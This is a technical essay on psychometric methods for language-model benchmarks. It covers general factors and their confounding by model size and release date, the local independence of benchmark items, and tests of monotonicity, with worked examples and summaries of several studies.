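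A plain one-factor model also fitted Ilić and Gignac's data badly. Their figure of 66 per cent comes from a model with a second factor for knowledge and reading, plus extra links between three pairs of tests. Federiakin found that one factor fitted better on a newer and harder set of benchmarks with 1,543 models, with an RMSEA of 0.134, or 0.092 after a correction for guessing. *AI Cartography* (2026) treats the single general factor as one of several structures that analysts should compare.

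### How the choice of models can create a factor

Suppose half the models in a sample are small and average 30 per cent on each of two benchmarks, while the other half are large and average 60 per cent on each. Among models of the same size, the two scores are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the two scores is 0.9. If more benchmarks follow the same pattern, a factor analysis will yield a general factor that accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. An analyst who sampled only the small models, or only the large ones, would find no general factor.

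The same thing would happen if a psychologist gave intelligence tests to children aged four to sixteen and ignored their ages. The strongest dimension would be development, as with Hattie's ten schoolchildren. Intelligence tests avoid this by comparing each child with others of the same age, but benchmark studies usually don't correct for a model's size or release date.

In the real data, Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's network. Scores on the factor rose most steeply with size below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. Kearns reports that an earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the largest of three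 factors and the logarithm of the parameter count. When Kearns fitted an alternative statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities, the dominant factor disappeared.

A correlation of 0.54 means that parameter count accounts for only 29 per cent of the variance in the factor that Ilić and Gignac found. But parameter count is a crude measure of scale, because two models of the same size may have had very different amounts of training. It is also debatable whether the effect of size is a distortion. If extra parameters make a model better at everything, size is a common cause much like the one Spearman had in mind. The effect is misleading when an analyst wants to know whether two skills are correlated among otherwise comparable models.

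Release date has a similar effect, because later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer analysed 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. After the removal of a straight-line trend over time, the figure was 77 per cent and all ten correlations were still positive. Date therefore inflated the factor without creating all of it. (These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 66 per cent above, because a component also absorbs variance specific to each test. If five tests all correlated at 0.5, one factor would account for 50 per cent of the variance, but the first component for 60.)

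Training data can also make scores correlate. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned from more of it will usually have seen more history, law and code. Differences in the amount and quality of this data would therefore raise or lower many scores at once. Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and tuning a model for those benchmarks may raise several scores together. Krakauer points out that human testing has no equivalent of this feedback loop.

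### Near-copies of one model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, adjust it slightly and submit the result to a leaderboard as a new entry. Paquin and Jain's MMLU data has 1,000 entries, 869 of them distinct, from only 50 combinations of base family and size.

In an extreme case, a sample might consist of 500 slight variants of one base model and 500 of another. If the first base model were better at both history and programming, scores in the two subjects would correlate strongly across the 1,000 entries. But this would effectively be a comparison of only two base models, and one could easily be better at both subjects by chance.

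Near-copies also make estimates look too precise. The correlation between two unrelated tests would typically be about 0.03 away from zero with 1,000 independent models, but about 0.14 away with 50. The effective number of independent models in the MMLU data is somewhere between 50 and 1,000, since variants of one base model differ, and some have had a lot of further training. Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for estimating the properties of items, but not for results that count models, so they also report model-level results without the duplicates.

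Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates in several ways, including by comparing the models' names, which left 591. Their results were very similar in larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415, so the most obvious copies didn't create the factor. But models with quite different names may still descend from the same base model, and filtering by name wouldn't remove them.

Random subsampling doesn't solve the problem either. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a study of creativity in 83 models, found one factor that accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance across six domains. The factor stayed stable across 500 random selections of 60 models, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual models. But each selection contains roughly the same mixture of sizes, dates and families as the full set, so a factor that came from the mixture would be just as stable.

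### A correlation that changes sign

A clearer test is to change the mix of models. Sha and Zhao examined six benchmarks on a later version of Hugging Face's leaderboard, including MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MuSR (reasoning puzzles in long stories, such as murder mysteries). The correlation between MATH and MuSR was about +0.50 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188.

Size can produce such a reversal. In the earlier example of small and large models, suppose the two benchmarks correlate at −0.6 among models of the same size, perhaps because developers focus on one skill at the expense of the other. Large models still do much better than small ones on both benchmarks, so the correlation across the whole sample is +0.84. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The positive correlation comes from the difference between small and large models, so someone choosing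 among models of the same size will tend to find that those better on one benchmark are worse on the other.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mainly to model size, but their own checks suggest that size explains only part of it. Among the 3,502 leaderboard models of known size, the correlation was still +0.32 after they controlled for size. In the subset, controlling for size barely changed the correlation, from −0.635 to −0.625. If size explained the whole reversal, the two corrected correlations should have been much closer.

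The selection of the 188 models may explain some of the rest. The subset consists of the models with publicly available scores on the parts of each benchmark, and well-known models are over-represented among them. Selection can create a negative correlation by itself. If models become well known by performing well overall, a well-known model with a poor MATH score probably scored well on other benchmarks. Sha and Zhao also mention differences in training style. They stress that the negative correlations are specific to this subset, and all 15 pairs of benchmarks correlate positively on the full leaderboard.

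The sign of the correlation affects how well a combined score can represent both benchmarks. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, any weighted sum of them with positive weights has a correlation of at most √((1 + ρ) / 2) with at least one of them. For MATH and MuSR, ρ is −0.64 among those 188 models, so the limit is 0.42. An overall ranking of the models on these two benchmarks would therefore be a poor guide to at least one of them.

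The strength of the general factor also varies with how good the models are. Sha and Zhao ranked the 4,576 models by overall score and analysed them 500 at a time. The effective dimensionality of the six benchmarks was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper-middle range, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the best models differ more in their strengths because their developers prioritise different things, such as reasoning, knowledge or following instructions.

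### Has the general factor weakened over time?

Krakauer makes a similar argument about the history of the field, using 39 prominent models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The analysis below covers those with scores on all four of these benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance in first component |
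|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The first component's share falls from 92 to 64 per cent with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024, developers all used larger networks and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Developers then began to specialise, and some models gained more in mathematics than in general knowledge.

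The explanation is plausible, but each period contains only three to eight models. To estimate what chance would produce, Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period, and in one shuffle out of twenty the first component explained 64 per cent or more of the variance. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The value for the last period could therefore reflect a strong factor, a weak one or none, and Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to test for a second factor. A somewhat firmer comparison uses five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, which tests expert-level science, and has seven models in each of the second and third periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent between those periods.

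Ceiling effects could also have contributed to the decline. Once most models score above 90 per cent on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and largely random, which weakens that benchmark's correlation with others.

The paper is also inconsistent about the number of correlations. One passage reports that all 28 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairs, the number shown in the accompanying figure. Eight benchmarks have 28 pairs, and the paper refers to eight elsewhere. This inconsistency doesn't affect the table above, but it makes it harder to tell which scores were used for which result.

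Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialisation. With the first component removed from the five-benchmark data, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of trade-offs between skills. But all five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25, regardless of the models' skills. The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence of specialisation: MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53.

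When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, instead of separating the periods, the first component's share of the variance never fell below 90 per cent and ended at 93. That final figure includes the recent models, which gave 64 per cent when analysed on their own. The recent models look specialised when compared with one another, but uniformly better than models from 2023.

### What the factor describes

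A general factor summarises how a particular group of models differs on a particular set of tests. Correlations between tests can't be calculated from one model's scores, so the percentage of variance the factor explains isn't a property of any single model. The figures of 66, 75 and 90 per cent come from different samples, so they don't show that the factor is getting stronger. These correlations also don't establish whether anything inside the models corresponds to the factor.

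The factor's strength also depends on the sample in human studies. Detterman and Daniel reported in 1989 that mental tests correlate most strongly among people with low IQs. But psychologists can usually name the population they are studying, such as the adults of one country, and try to draw a representative sample from it. Kearns doubts that models form a population in this sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, the field changes quickly, and developers choose how large to make each model. A leaderboard contains whatever people chose to build and submit, so a general factor found there may not appear in a different set of models.

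It can still be useful for prediction if the new models resemble those in the sample. Someone replacing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one can reasonably expect better scores on both MATH and MuSR. But among the 111 models in Sha and Zhao's subset with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the two scores correlated at −0.68, so someone choosing between models of that size would need to check both.

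## Are answers to different questions independent once ability is accounted for?

Local independence can fail even when evaluators put each benchmark question to a language model in a fresh session, as they usually do. The model can't tire, and a mistake on one question can't carry over to the next. But the assumption concerns a group of respondents with the same ability, and models of equal ability can still differ in ways that affect several questions at once.

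Suppose two questions ask for the answer in the same unusual format. Among models of equal ability, half handle the format well and have an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, while the other half have a 20 per cent chance. Any one model's two answers are independent. But across the group, 50 per cent of models answer each question correctly and 34 per cent answer both correctly, compared with 25 per cent if the answers were independent, which gives a residual correlation of 0.36. In the terms of *AI Cartography*, the measurement model has left out a trait, here skill with the format, and this omission leaves a correlation between answers to all the questions that depend on it.

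### What questions can share

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) lists four reading tests that ask several questions about each passage (DROP, QuAC, RACE and SQuAD) and a mathematics test, MGSM, that asks each question in many languages. Paquin and Jain point out that MMLU items within a subject share a topic, source, authorship and format. Questions written from the same template and questions that some models have memorised can also be linked. Questions that look unrelated can be linked if they draw on the same website and only some developers trained on it.

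Putting several questions into one prompt creates a different kind of dependence, which affects even a single model's answers. The model's earlier answers become part of the text it is continuing, so it may repeat an error or keep choosing the same letter. Asking each question in a separate session removes this problem. Near-copies among the models create dependence between models (the rows of the response matrix), whereas local independence concerns questions (the columns).

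There is some direct evidence that items with similar content remain linked once ability is accounted for. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the criteria in grading rubrics as items and individual language model responses as respondents. An overall quality score explained 73 to 85 per cent of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. After accounting for that score, the share of pairs still linked was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above chance for the criteria with the most similar wording, and within 0.7 points of chance for the least similar. Links between separate benchmark questions may be weaker, because both criteria in a pair apply to the same response and one sentence can satisfy both.

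### Yen's Q3

In 1984 the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed a statistic called Q3 for finding linked items. The analyst first fits an item response model to the response matrix to predict each respondent's probability of answering each item correctly. The residual is the actual score (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus this probability, so a predicted probability of 0.73 gives a residual of 0.27 for a right answer and −0.73 for a wrong one. Q3 for two items is the correlation between their residuals across all respondents. It is high when AI models that do better than predicted on one item also tend to do so on the other.

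Even when no questions are linked, Q3, the correlation between two questions' residuals, is slightly negative on average. This is because the analyst estimates each respondent's ability from the same answers, which makes that respondent's residuals roughly cancel out. For n questions the average is about −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten questions and −0.001 for a thousand. The adjusted Q3 corrects for this by subtracting the average over all pairs.

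A common rule flags pairs of questions with an adjusted Q3 above 0.20. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* traces the rule to simulations by Christensen and colleagues, in which the critical value stayed about 0.2 above the average Q3. Other researchers have used cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7, and *Development of an exercise programme for balance abilities* notes that there is little evidence for any of them.

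Two items flagged for dependence aren't necessarily redundant. In *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning*, a study of a questionnaire for women with breast cancer, an item about numbness at rest and another about numbness during activity had an adjusted Q3 of 0.70. The researchers judged them to be clinically related but to measure different things.

### Score tests

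A score test checks for the same links by estimating how much the model's fit would improve if two particular items were allowed to have a residual correlation. The analyst fits the model once, with every residual correlation set to zero, and then estimates the improvement from the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood at zero, without refitting.

Suppose that allowing a residual correlation of r changes the log-likelihood by about 80r − 200r². The improvement is greatest at r = 0.2, which is the estimate of the residual correlation, and the improvement there is 8. The test statistic is twice that, 16, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. A negative estimate would mean that the two items are less positively correlated than the model predicts.

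With many respondents, a score test detects very weak dependence between answers to different questions. For continuous scores from 3,000 respondents, a residual correlation of 0.04 is statistically significant, although it is only a fifth of the usual threshold for Q3.

### Few strong links within five benchmarks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calculated Q3 for five benchmarks while building an adaptive test, which chooses each question to suit the language model's estimated ability. They fitted a three-parameter model to each benchmark separately, using answers from between 3,467 and 4,680 language models on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The benchmarks included ARC, which contains science questions, and WinoGrande, which tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to.

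| Benchmark | Items | Mean Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 | Above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and they attribute the flagged pairs to shared templates or overlapping topics. The mean Q3 is weak evidence for local independence. Residuals roughly cancel whether or not items are linked, so the mean would be near zero even on a test with groups of strongly linked items.

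The share of pairs above 0.20 is more informative, but even a small share can mean many such pairs per item. If 1 per cent of all pairs on HellaSwag exceed the threshold, the average item exceeds it with about 56 others. The same share on GSM8K, which has fewer items, gives two or three.

Some of these pairs could be due to chance, because some of the models are near-copies of each other. If the 3,467 models in the HellaSwag data carried only as much information as 150 independent ones, about 0.7 per cent of pairs of unrelated questions would exceed 0.20. But GSM8K's data come from the same leaderboard and have far fewer flagged pairs, which suggests that chance explains only some of HellaSwag's flagged pairs.

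### Persistent links across six benchmarks

*AI Cartography* reaches a less reassuring conclusion. Its data cover 4,287 models submitted to a later version of the leaderboard by March 2025, and 20,743 items from six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH, MuSR, BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and IFEval (which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions). Because fitting all the items at once would take too much computing, the researchers drew a small random set of items from each benchmark, fitted six factor structures to it, and repeated this 400 times.

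The table gives the median results. RMSEA measures misfit, as before. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a structure that fits no better than assuming all items are unrelated. Analysts usually want at least 0.95. The correlation gap (SRMR) is the typical difference between observed and predicted correlations, and 0.08 or less counts as good. The last column gives the chance that, among answers held out of the fitting, a structure predicts a higher value for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50.

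| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | Correlation gap | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors, one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
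| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

The most flexible structure, in the last row, reproduces the correlations best but predicts new answers little better than guessing, so it has probably fitted noise. The researchers chose the bifactor structure as their working model. It predicts new answers best and fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all replications, but its CFI and correlation gap miss the usual standards by a wide margin.

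Score tests then showed residual links between items under every structure, including the bifactor one. Near-identical questions probably aren't the main cause, because a small random sample seldom includes two of them. The clearest case of a link weaker than a structure predicted was between MuSR and IFEval. Federiakin also found negative residual correlations between IFEval and both MuSR and GPQA, in data from the same leaderboard.

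Training for chat may be part of the reason. In a further analysis that controlled for size and contributor, models that used a chat template (a fixed layout for conversations) scored 1.82 points higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 points lower on the MuSR factor. This is only an association, since developers didn't assign templates at random.

Other differences between developers could link items in the same way. The account that submitted a model explained about 9 per cent of the variance in benchmark scores, and the model's architecture explained 4 per cent. Submitters differ in their training data and methods, which the leaderboard mostly doesn't record.

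The researchers also checked how much the benchmark labels matter by shuffling them among the items and refitting the structures. The bifactor structure's average CFI fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, so random groups explained the correlations nearly as well as the real benchmarks. Some of the bifactor structure's advantage therefore comes from its flexibility, and many of the links are between items from different benchmarks.

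### Do the two findings conflict?

The two studies share no benchmark, so they don't directly contradict each other. Averaging explains why the mean Q3 is so close to zero, but not why so few pairs exceed 0.20, since that is a count of individual pairs.

Item selection might explain some of the difference. *AI Cartography* drew its items at random. Before calculating Q3, Li and colleagues removed items that more than 95 per cent of models solved and items whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. The second criterion may have removed some linked items, because an item that depends mainly on something other than ability could have a low correlation with the total score. Selection is a more plausible explanation for HellaSwag, which lost nearly half its items, than for GSM8K, which lost only 13 of its 1,319 test problems and still has the fewest flagged pairs.

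Analysing several benchmarks together can also reveal traits that connect questions in different benchmarks, such as a link between MuSR and IFEval. Separate models can't detect these links, and each one estimates its own ability, which absorbs whatever all the items in that benchmark share. When *AI Cartography* fits one general factor to all the benchmarks, that shared variance has to go into a benchmark factor or remain as a residual.

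Most of the disagreement, however, is probably about what counts as a violation. A threshold of 0.20 detects only strong links, while score tests on thousands of models also detect weak ones. The residual links may be of similar size in the two studies. On HellaSwag, 1 per cent of adjusted Q3 values are above about 0.20, as would be expected from a bell curve around zero if the typical size of the values were 0.09. The bifactor structure leaves a typical correlation gap of 0.12, which would be roughly 0.1 on the Q3 scale because right-or-wrong scoring weakens correlations. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that strict local independence fails in both datasets and that most of the links are weak.

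### What dependence costs

Weak links can still matter if there are enough of them. Survey statisticians calculate the cost with Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the effective number of items, the number of independent items that would carry as much information.

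If a test has 100 items in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers within each group, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The 100 items then provide as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3, or about 1.7. For a model that answers 60 per cent of the items correctly, the standard error rises from 4.9 to 8.5 percentage points.

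Yet only 200 of the 4,950 pairs in this test, or 4 per cent, are linked, and the average correlation over all pairs is 0.02. Those two figures alone might make the items look nearly independent. Large groups of related items can greatly reduce the information in a test even if no pair is strongly correlated. A thousand items in ten groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.05 inside groups, carry as much information as about 168 independent items, though no pair comes near the 0.20 threshold. The low percentages on HellaSwag and GSM8K therefore don't show how much information those benchmarks lose.

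Dependence between items is a particular problem for adaptive tests, because they use the standard error to decide when to stop. Li and colleagues stop testing a model once the calculated standard error of its ability estimate reaches a target, such as 0.1. If the chosen items were as dependent as those in the 100-item example, the true standard error would be 0.17. Choosing a few dozen items from thousands makes it less likely that linked items appear together. But linked items can appear more discriminating than they are, and the selection procedure tends to choose items that appear discriminating.

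Accounting for dependence between questions changed the conclusions of Paquin and Jain's comparison of what makes MMLU questions hard in STEM and in other subjects. When they treated the questions as independent, five of their nine text features differed significantly between the two groups after correction for multiple tests. Allowing for dependence within the 57 subjects raised the standard errors by a median factor of 1.65, and only the difference for names and other specific entities remained significant under their strictest test.

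The effective sample size has been described as closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, the number of items. That is reasonable for comparisons between whole subjects, but it overstates the loss of information about the features. Increasing the standard errors by a factor of 1.65 reduces the information to 37 per cent, equivalent to about 5,200 items.

### Clustered standard errors

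Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that corrects the uncertainty of an average score. Both this method and the ordinary one start by subtracting the model's average score from its score on each question. The ordinary method squares these deviations and adds them up. The clustered method first adds the deviations within each group of questions, then squares the group totals and adds those up.

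Suppose a model answers two questions about one passage correctly and two about another passage incorrectly. Its average is 0.5, and the deviations are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Their squares sum to 1, which gives an ordinary standard error of √1 / 4 = 0.25. The clustered standard error adds the deviations within each passage before squaring. The passage totals are 1 and −1, and their squares sum to 2, so the standard error is √2 / 4 = 0.35, the same as for two independent observations. If each passage had one right and one wrong answer, the passage totals and the clustered standard error would be zero, so clustering can also make a standard error smaller.

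This method compares one model's answers to different questions, whereas Q3 compares different models' answers to the same two questions. A passage that is easy for every model raises the correlation between a single model's answers about it, but doesn't violate local independence, because the items' difficulty parameters account for it. Clustered standard errors still need to include this effect because they describe how much the score might change with a different set of passages, which might contain more easy ones.

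The method assumes that the groups are known, independent of one another and numerous. With few groups, it underestimates the error. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and a false-positive rate of 8 to 12 per cent instead of 5 when there are only 11 to 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on the resulting confidence intervals in small evaluations. It proposes a Bayesian alternative, in which each group has its own success rate drawn from a distribution around the model's overall rate. Another option, used by the software library *evalci* (2026), also requires known groups. It resamples whole groups of questions many times and measures how much the score varies.

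### Group factors and single items

Unlike clustered standard errors, which only widen the margin of error, a model with group factors changes the score itself. Each answer depends on general ability and on a second ability that affects only the items in its group, as in the bifactor structure. The second ability accounts for the remaining correlation between answers in the group, so the model no longer treats those answers as separate evidence of general ability.

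In the usual version, the analyst assumes that the group abilities are unrelated to one another and to general ability. Estimating them also requires many items per group. *AI Cartography* used small samples of items, and its estimates of the group abilities had reliabilities of 0.68 for IFEval and 0.62 for MATH, but below 0.30 for the other four benchmarks.

Models may also rank differently on the new score. When the researchers ranked models by the general factor, after accounting for size, tuning and contributor, only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1 per cent of the leaderboard stayed there, while about 90 per cent of those in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. Removing the benchmark factors discards information about specific skills along with shared quirks of format, so the new ranking isn't necessarily better for someone who needs those skills.

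A simpler remedy is to keep one item from each group. This needs no extra statistical model, but it assumes the remaining items would add little. In the 100-item example, it would leave 20 independent items, while the full test is equivalent to 33. Adding up the five answers in each group and treating the total as one item scored from 0 to 5 keeps more of the information.

These remedies work well for shared passages, because anyone can see which questions belong to which passage. Questions linked by a shared training source are not labeled. An analyst can search for these groups with Q3 or score tests, but some pairs will look linked by chance, so any groups found need checking on models not used in the search.

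## Do better models do at least as well on every question?

Monotonicity is the assumption that success on an item never becomes less likely as ability rises. Analysts can't check this directly because ability is unobservable. *Evaluating Manifest Monotonicity Using Bayes Factors* (Tijmstra, Hoijtink and Sijtsma, 2015) explains how they test it indirectly. If one ability explains the answers and local independence holds, monotonicity implies that respondents who score higher on the other items do at least as well on this one. If success on the item clearly falls as those scores rise, at least one of the three assumptions is wrong.

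### Looking for curves that fall

The quickest check uses the 2PL, in which an item's curve slopes downwards if its discrimination, a, is negative. With a = −1, the chance of a correct answer falls from 73 per cent for a respondent one unit below the item's difficulty to 27 per cent for a respondent one unit above it.

Many standard programs can't estimate a negative discrimination, because they force discrimination to be positive. A tutorial for Stan, a widely used language for statistical modelling, does this by giving the logarithm of discrimination a normal distribution, and warns that the assumption may be inappropriate in some contexts. *Intro to IRT*, a tutorial for language-model researchers, does the same. When success on an item falls with ability, the closest fit these programs can produce is a nearly flat curve, so the item looks uninformative rather than reversed. Positive estimates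 from these programs are therefore no evidence that monotonicity holds.

The statistician Gelman (2018) objected to constraining discrimination to be positive because real items can have zero or negative discrimination, and he preferred to find such items from the data. Wallmark and colleagues would always enforce monotonicity, to keep θ meaningful. An analyst can use both approaches at different stages, leaving the sign of discrimination unconstrained while looking for bad items, repairing or removing those items, and then enforcing positive discrimination when scoring the models.

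Even an unconstrained 2PL detects only the overall direction of a curve. If success rises with ability and then dips among the best respondents, the estimate of *a* may still be positive. To find such dips, analysts group respondents by rest score, the number of other items they answered correctly, and compare success rates between the groups. Including the item itself would distort the comparison. In a five-item test, everybody with a total of 5 solved the item and everybody with a total of 0 missed it, so the success rate would rise from 0 to 100 per cent between those groups even if the item were unrelated to the others.

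Comparing many groups produces false alarms. *Gaining power in multiple testing of interval hypotheses via conditionalization* (2018) gives an example from Raven's matrices, a visual reasoning test. For one item, test takers were split into seven groups by their score on the other items. In four of the 21 pairs of groups, the higher-scoring group did worse on the item. The largest reversal had a p-value of 0.010. The usual correction for the number of comparisons multiplies this by 21, and the result, 0.21, is not evidence of a violation. A less severe correction proposed in the paper multiplies by 4 and gives 0.04.

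The number of respondents matters too. Analysts often ignore falls below 3 percentage points, because in large samples even trivial falls become statistically significant. In small samples, they can miss severe falls. Crișan, Tendeiro and Meijer (2021), in *The Crit coefficient in Mokken scale analysis*, simulated ten-item tests in which one item's curve ran the wrong way. An index that combines the number, size and significance of the falls caught that item in 7 per cent of samples of 100 respondents, and in nearly all samples of 500. AI datasets often have only about 100 models too, but their many items make the rest score more reliable, so the check may work better with AI data than these simulations suggest.

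Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never falls, without assuming an S-shape. Suppose four models, ordered from weakest to strongest, solve an item 20, 50, 40 and 90 per cent of the time. The rate falls from 50 to 40, so the procedure replaces both with their average, which gives 20, 45, 45 and 90. If averaging creates a new fall, the procedure includes the neighbouring rate in the average too. The further the original rates are from the fitted ones, the stronger the evidence against monotonicity.

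### Six models and twenty answers

In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined benchmark items with BSDProbe, a procedure that uses isotonic regression. They ordered six models by their accuracy on a benchmark and collected 20 answers to each item from each model. Their main set of models was the open-weight Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

For each item, they fitted a never-falling curve to the six success rates and measured how much worse it explained the answers than the rates themselves did. The method is a likelihood-ratio test from Tijmstra, Hessen and colleagues, in *Testing Manifest Monotonicity Using Order-Constrained Statistical Inference*. It treats a model's 20 answers as independent draws with a fixed chance of success. If a model gets k answers right, its observed rate is c = k / 20, and the fitted curve gives it the rate f, the test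 statistic is

D = 2 × the sum over models of [k ln(c / f) + (20 − k) ln((1 − c) / (1 − f))]

Suppose there are only two models, and the weaker gets 15 of 20 right while the stronger gets 8. The best-fitting curve that never falls gives both the same rate, 23 out of 40, or 57.5 per cent. The weaker model adds 15 ln(0.75 / 0.575) + 5 ln(0.25 / 0.425) = 1.33 to the sum, and the stronger adds 8 ln(0.40 / 0.575) + 12 ln(0.60 / 0.425) = 1.23. D is twice the total, or about 5.1. If the weaker model had got 8 right and the stronger 15, the curve would fit exactly and D would be 0.

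Whether 5.1 is large depends on the number of models. With only two models that had the same chance of success, D would exceed roughly 2.7 by luck in 5 per cent of cases, so 5.1 would count as a violation. With six models, accidental reversals are more likely and the equivalent cut-off is about 9, so 5.1 would not count. Hu and colleagues calibrated the test by simulating answers from 217 patterns in which the success rate never falls as models improve. They flagged an item only if its D would be rare under all of these patterns.

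Some items are far beyond the cut-off. One GSM8K question asks how many reports Vince staples between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. if he staples 30 every 15 minutes. The correct answer is 1,800, but the official answer is 360, which would be right if he stopped at 11 a.m. From weakest to strongest, the Qwen3 models matched the official answer 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 times out of 20. The best-fitting curve that never falls is flat at 23 per cent, and D is 81.

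The table shows the share of items that Hu and colleagues flagged with each of three sets of models. PopQA and TriviaQA consist of short factual questions. The mixed set contains three Llama models, two GLM models and one from DeepSeek.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA | 20% | 20% | 27% |
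| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH | 8% | 4% | 7% |

### Why so many items are flagged

A test at the 5 per cent level can wrongly flag up to 5 per cent of sound items, so chance could in principle explain the 4 per cent flagged in GSM8K and MATH with the Qwen2.5 models, but not rates of 32 or 56 per cent. The share of sound items wrongly flagged is probably below 5 per cent, because the cut-off is calibrated for the worst case and an item with a clearly rising curve will seldom reach it.

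With 20 answers per model, however, the test can detect quite small reversals. Suppose the five weaker models answer an item correctly every time and the strongest does so 16 times out of 20. D is then about 15, well above the cut-off. Such an item would count as much as the stapling question towards the percentages in the table. The number of answers also affects which items the test flags. When Hu and colleagues used 5 of the 20 answers from each Qwen3 model, they reached the same decision as with all 20 on only 65 per cent of GPQA items.

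Ordering the models by total score also assumes a single ability. If one model is better at physics and another at chemistry, and the physics specialist has the higher total, some chemistry items will appear to violate monotonicity even if success on them rises steadily with ability in chemistry. And when two totals are nearly equal, the order is close to arbitrary. On MATH, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 86.0 per cent and the one with 8 billion scored 85.9, so the smaller model ranks higher. On any item where the two differ, the lower-ranked model is about as likely to do better as the higher-ranked one.

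The share of GSM8K items flagged depends heavily on the choice of models, and was 4 per cent in one set and 28 per cent in another. Close scores alone do not seem to explain the high rate among the mixed models. Four of them scored between 92 and 95 per cent, so small differences determined their order, but the best four Qwen3 models are just as close together and that family's rate is only 9 per cent. Models from one developer probably have similar training and tend to fail on the same items, whereas models from different developers fail on different ones.

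The order of the mixed models may also have been wrong for GSM8K. Hu and colleagues write in one place that they ordered models separately for each benchmark, and in another that they chose one order for each type of task. If they used one order per type, GSM8K would share an order with MATH. The larger GLM model, the best of the six on MATH, would then count as the strongest on GSM8K even though two others beat it there, and that alone would create some reversals.

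Much of GPQA's high rate could instead come from how weak models guess, though Hu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Its questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25 per cent, and the two weakest Qwen3 models scored only 29 and 30 per cent. A model that can't solve a question may favour one answer position. If it always chooses A, and the options stay in the same order, it will get 20 out of 20 on the quarter of items where A is correct and 0 on the rest. A better model that works out the right answer 12 times in 20 will then seem to do worse on that quarter. On the one GPQA item they describe in detail, the weakest model was right 19 times out of 20 and the other five were each right between 0 and 4 times, but that item lists the correct answer twice, which may explain the result instead.

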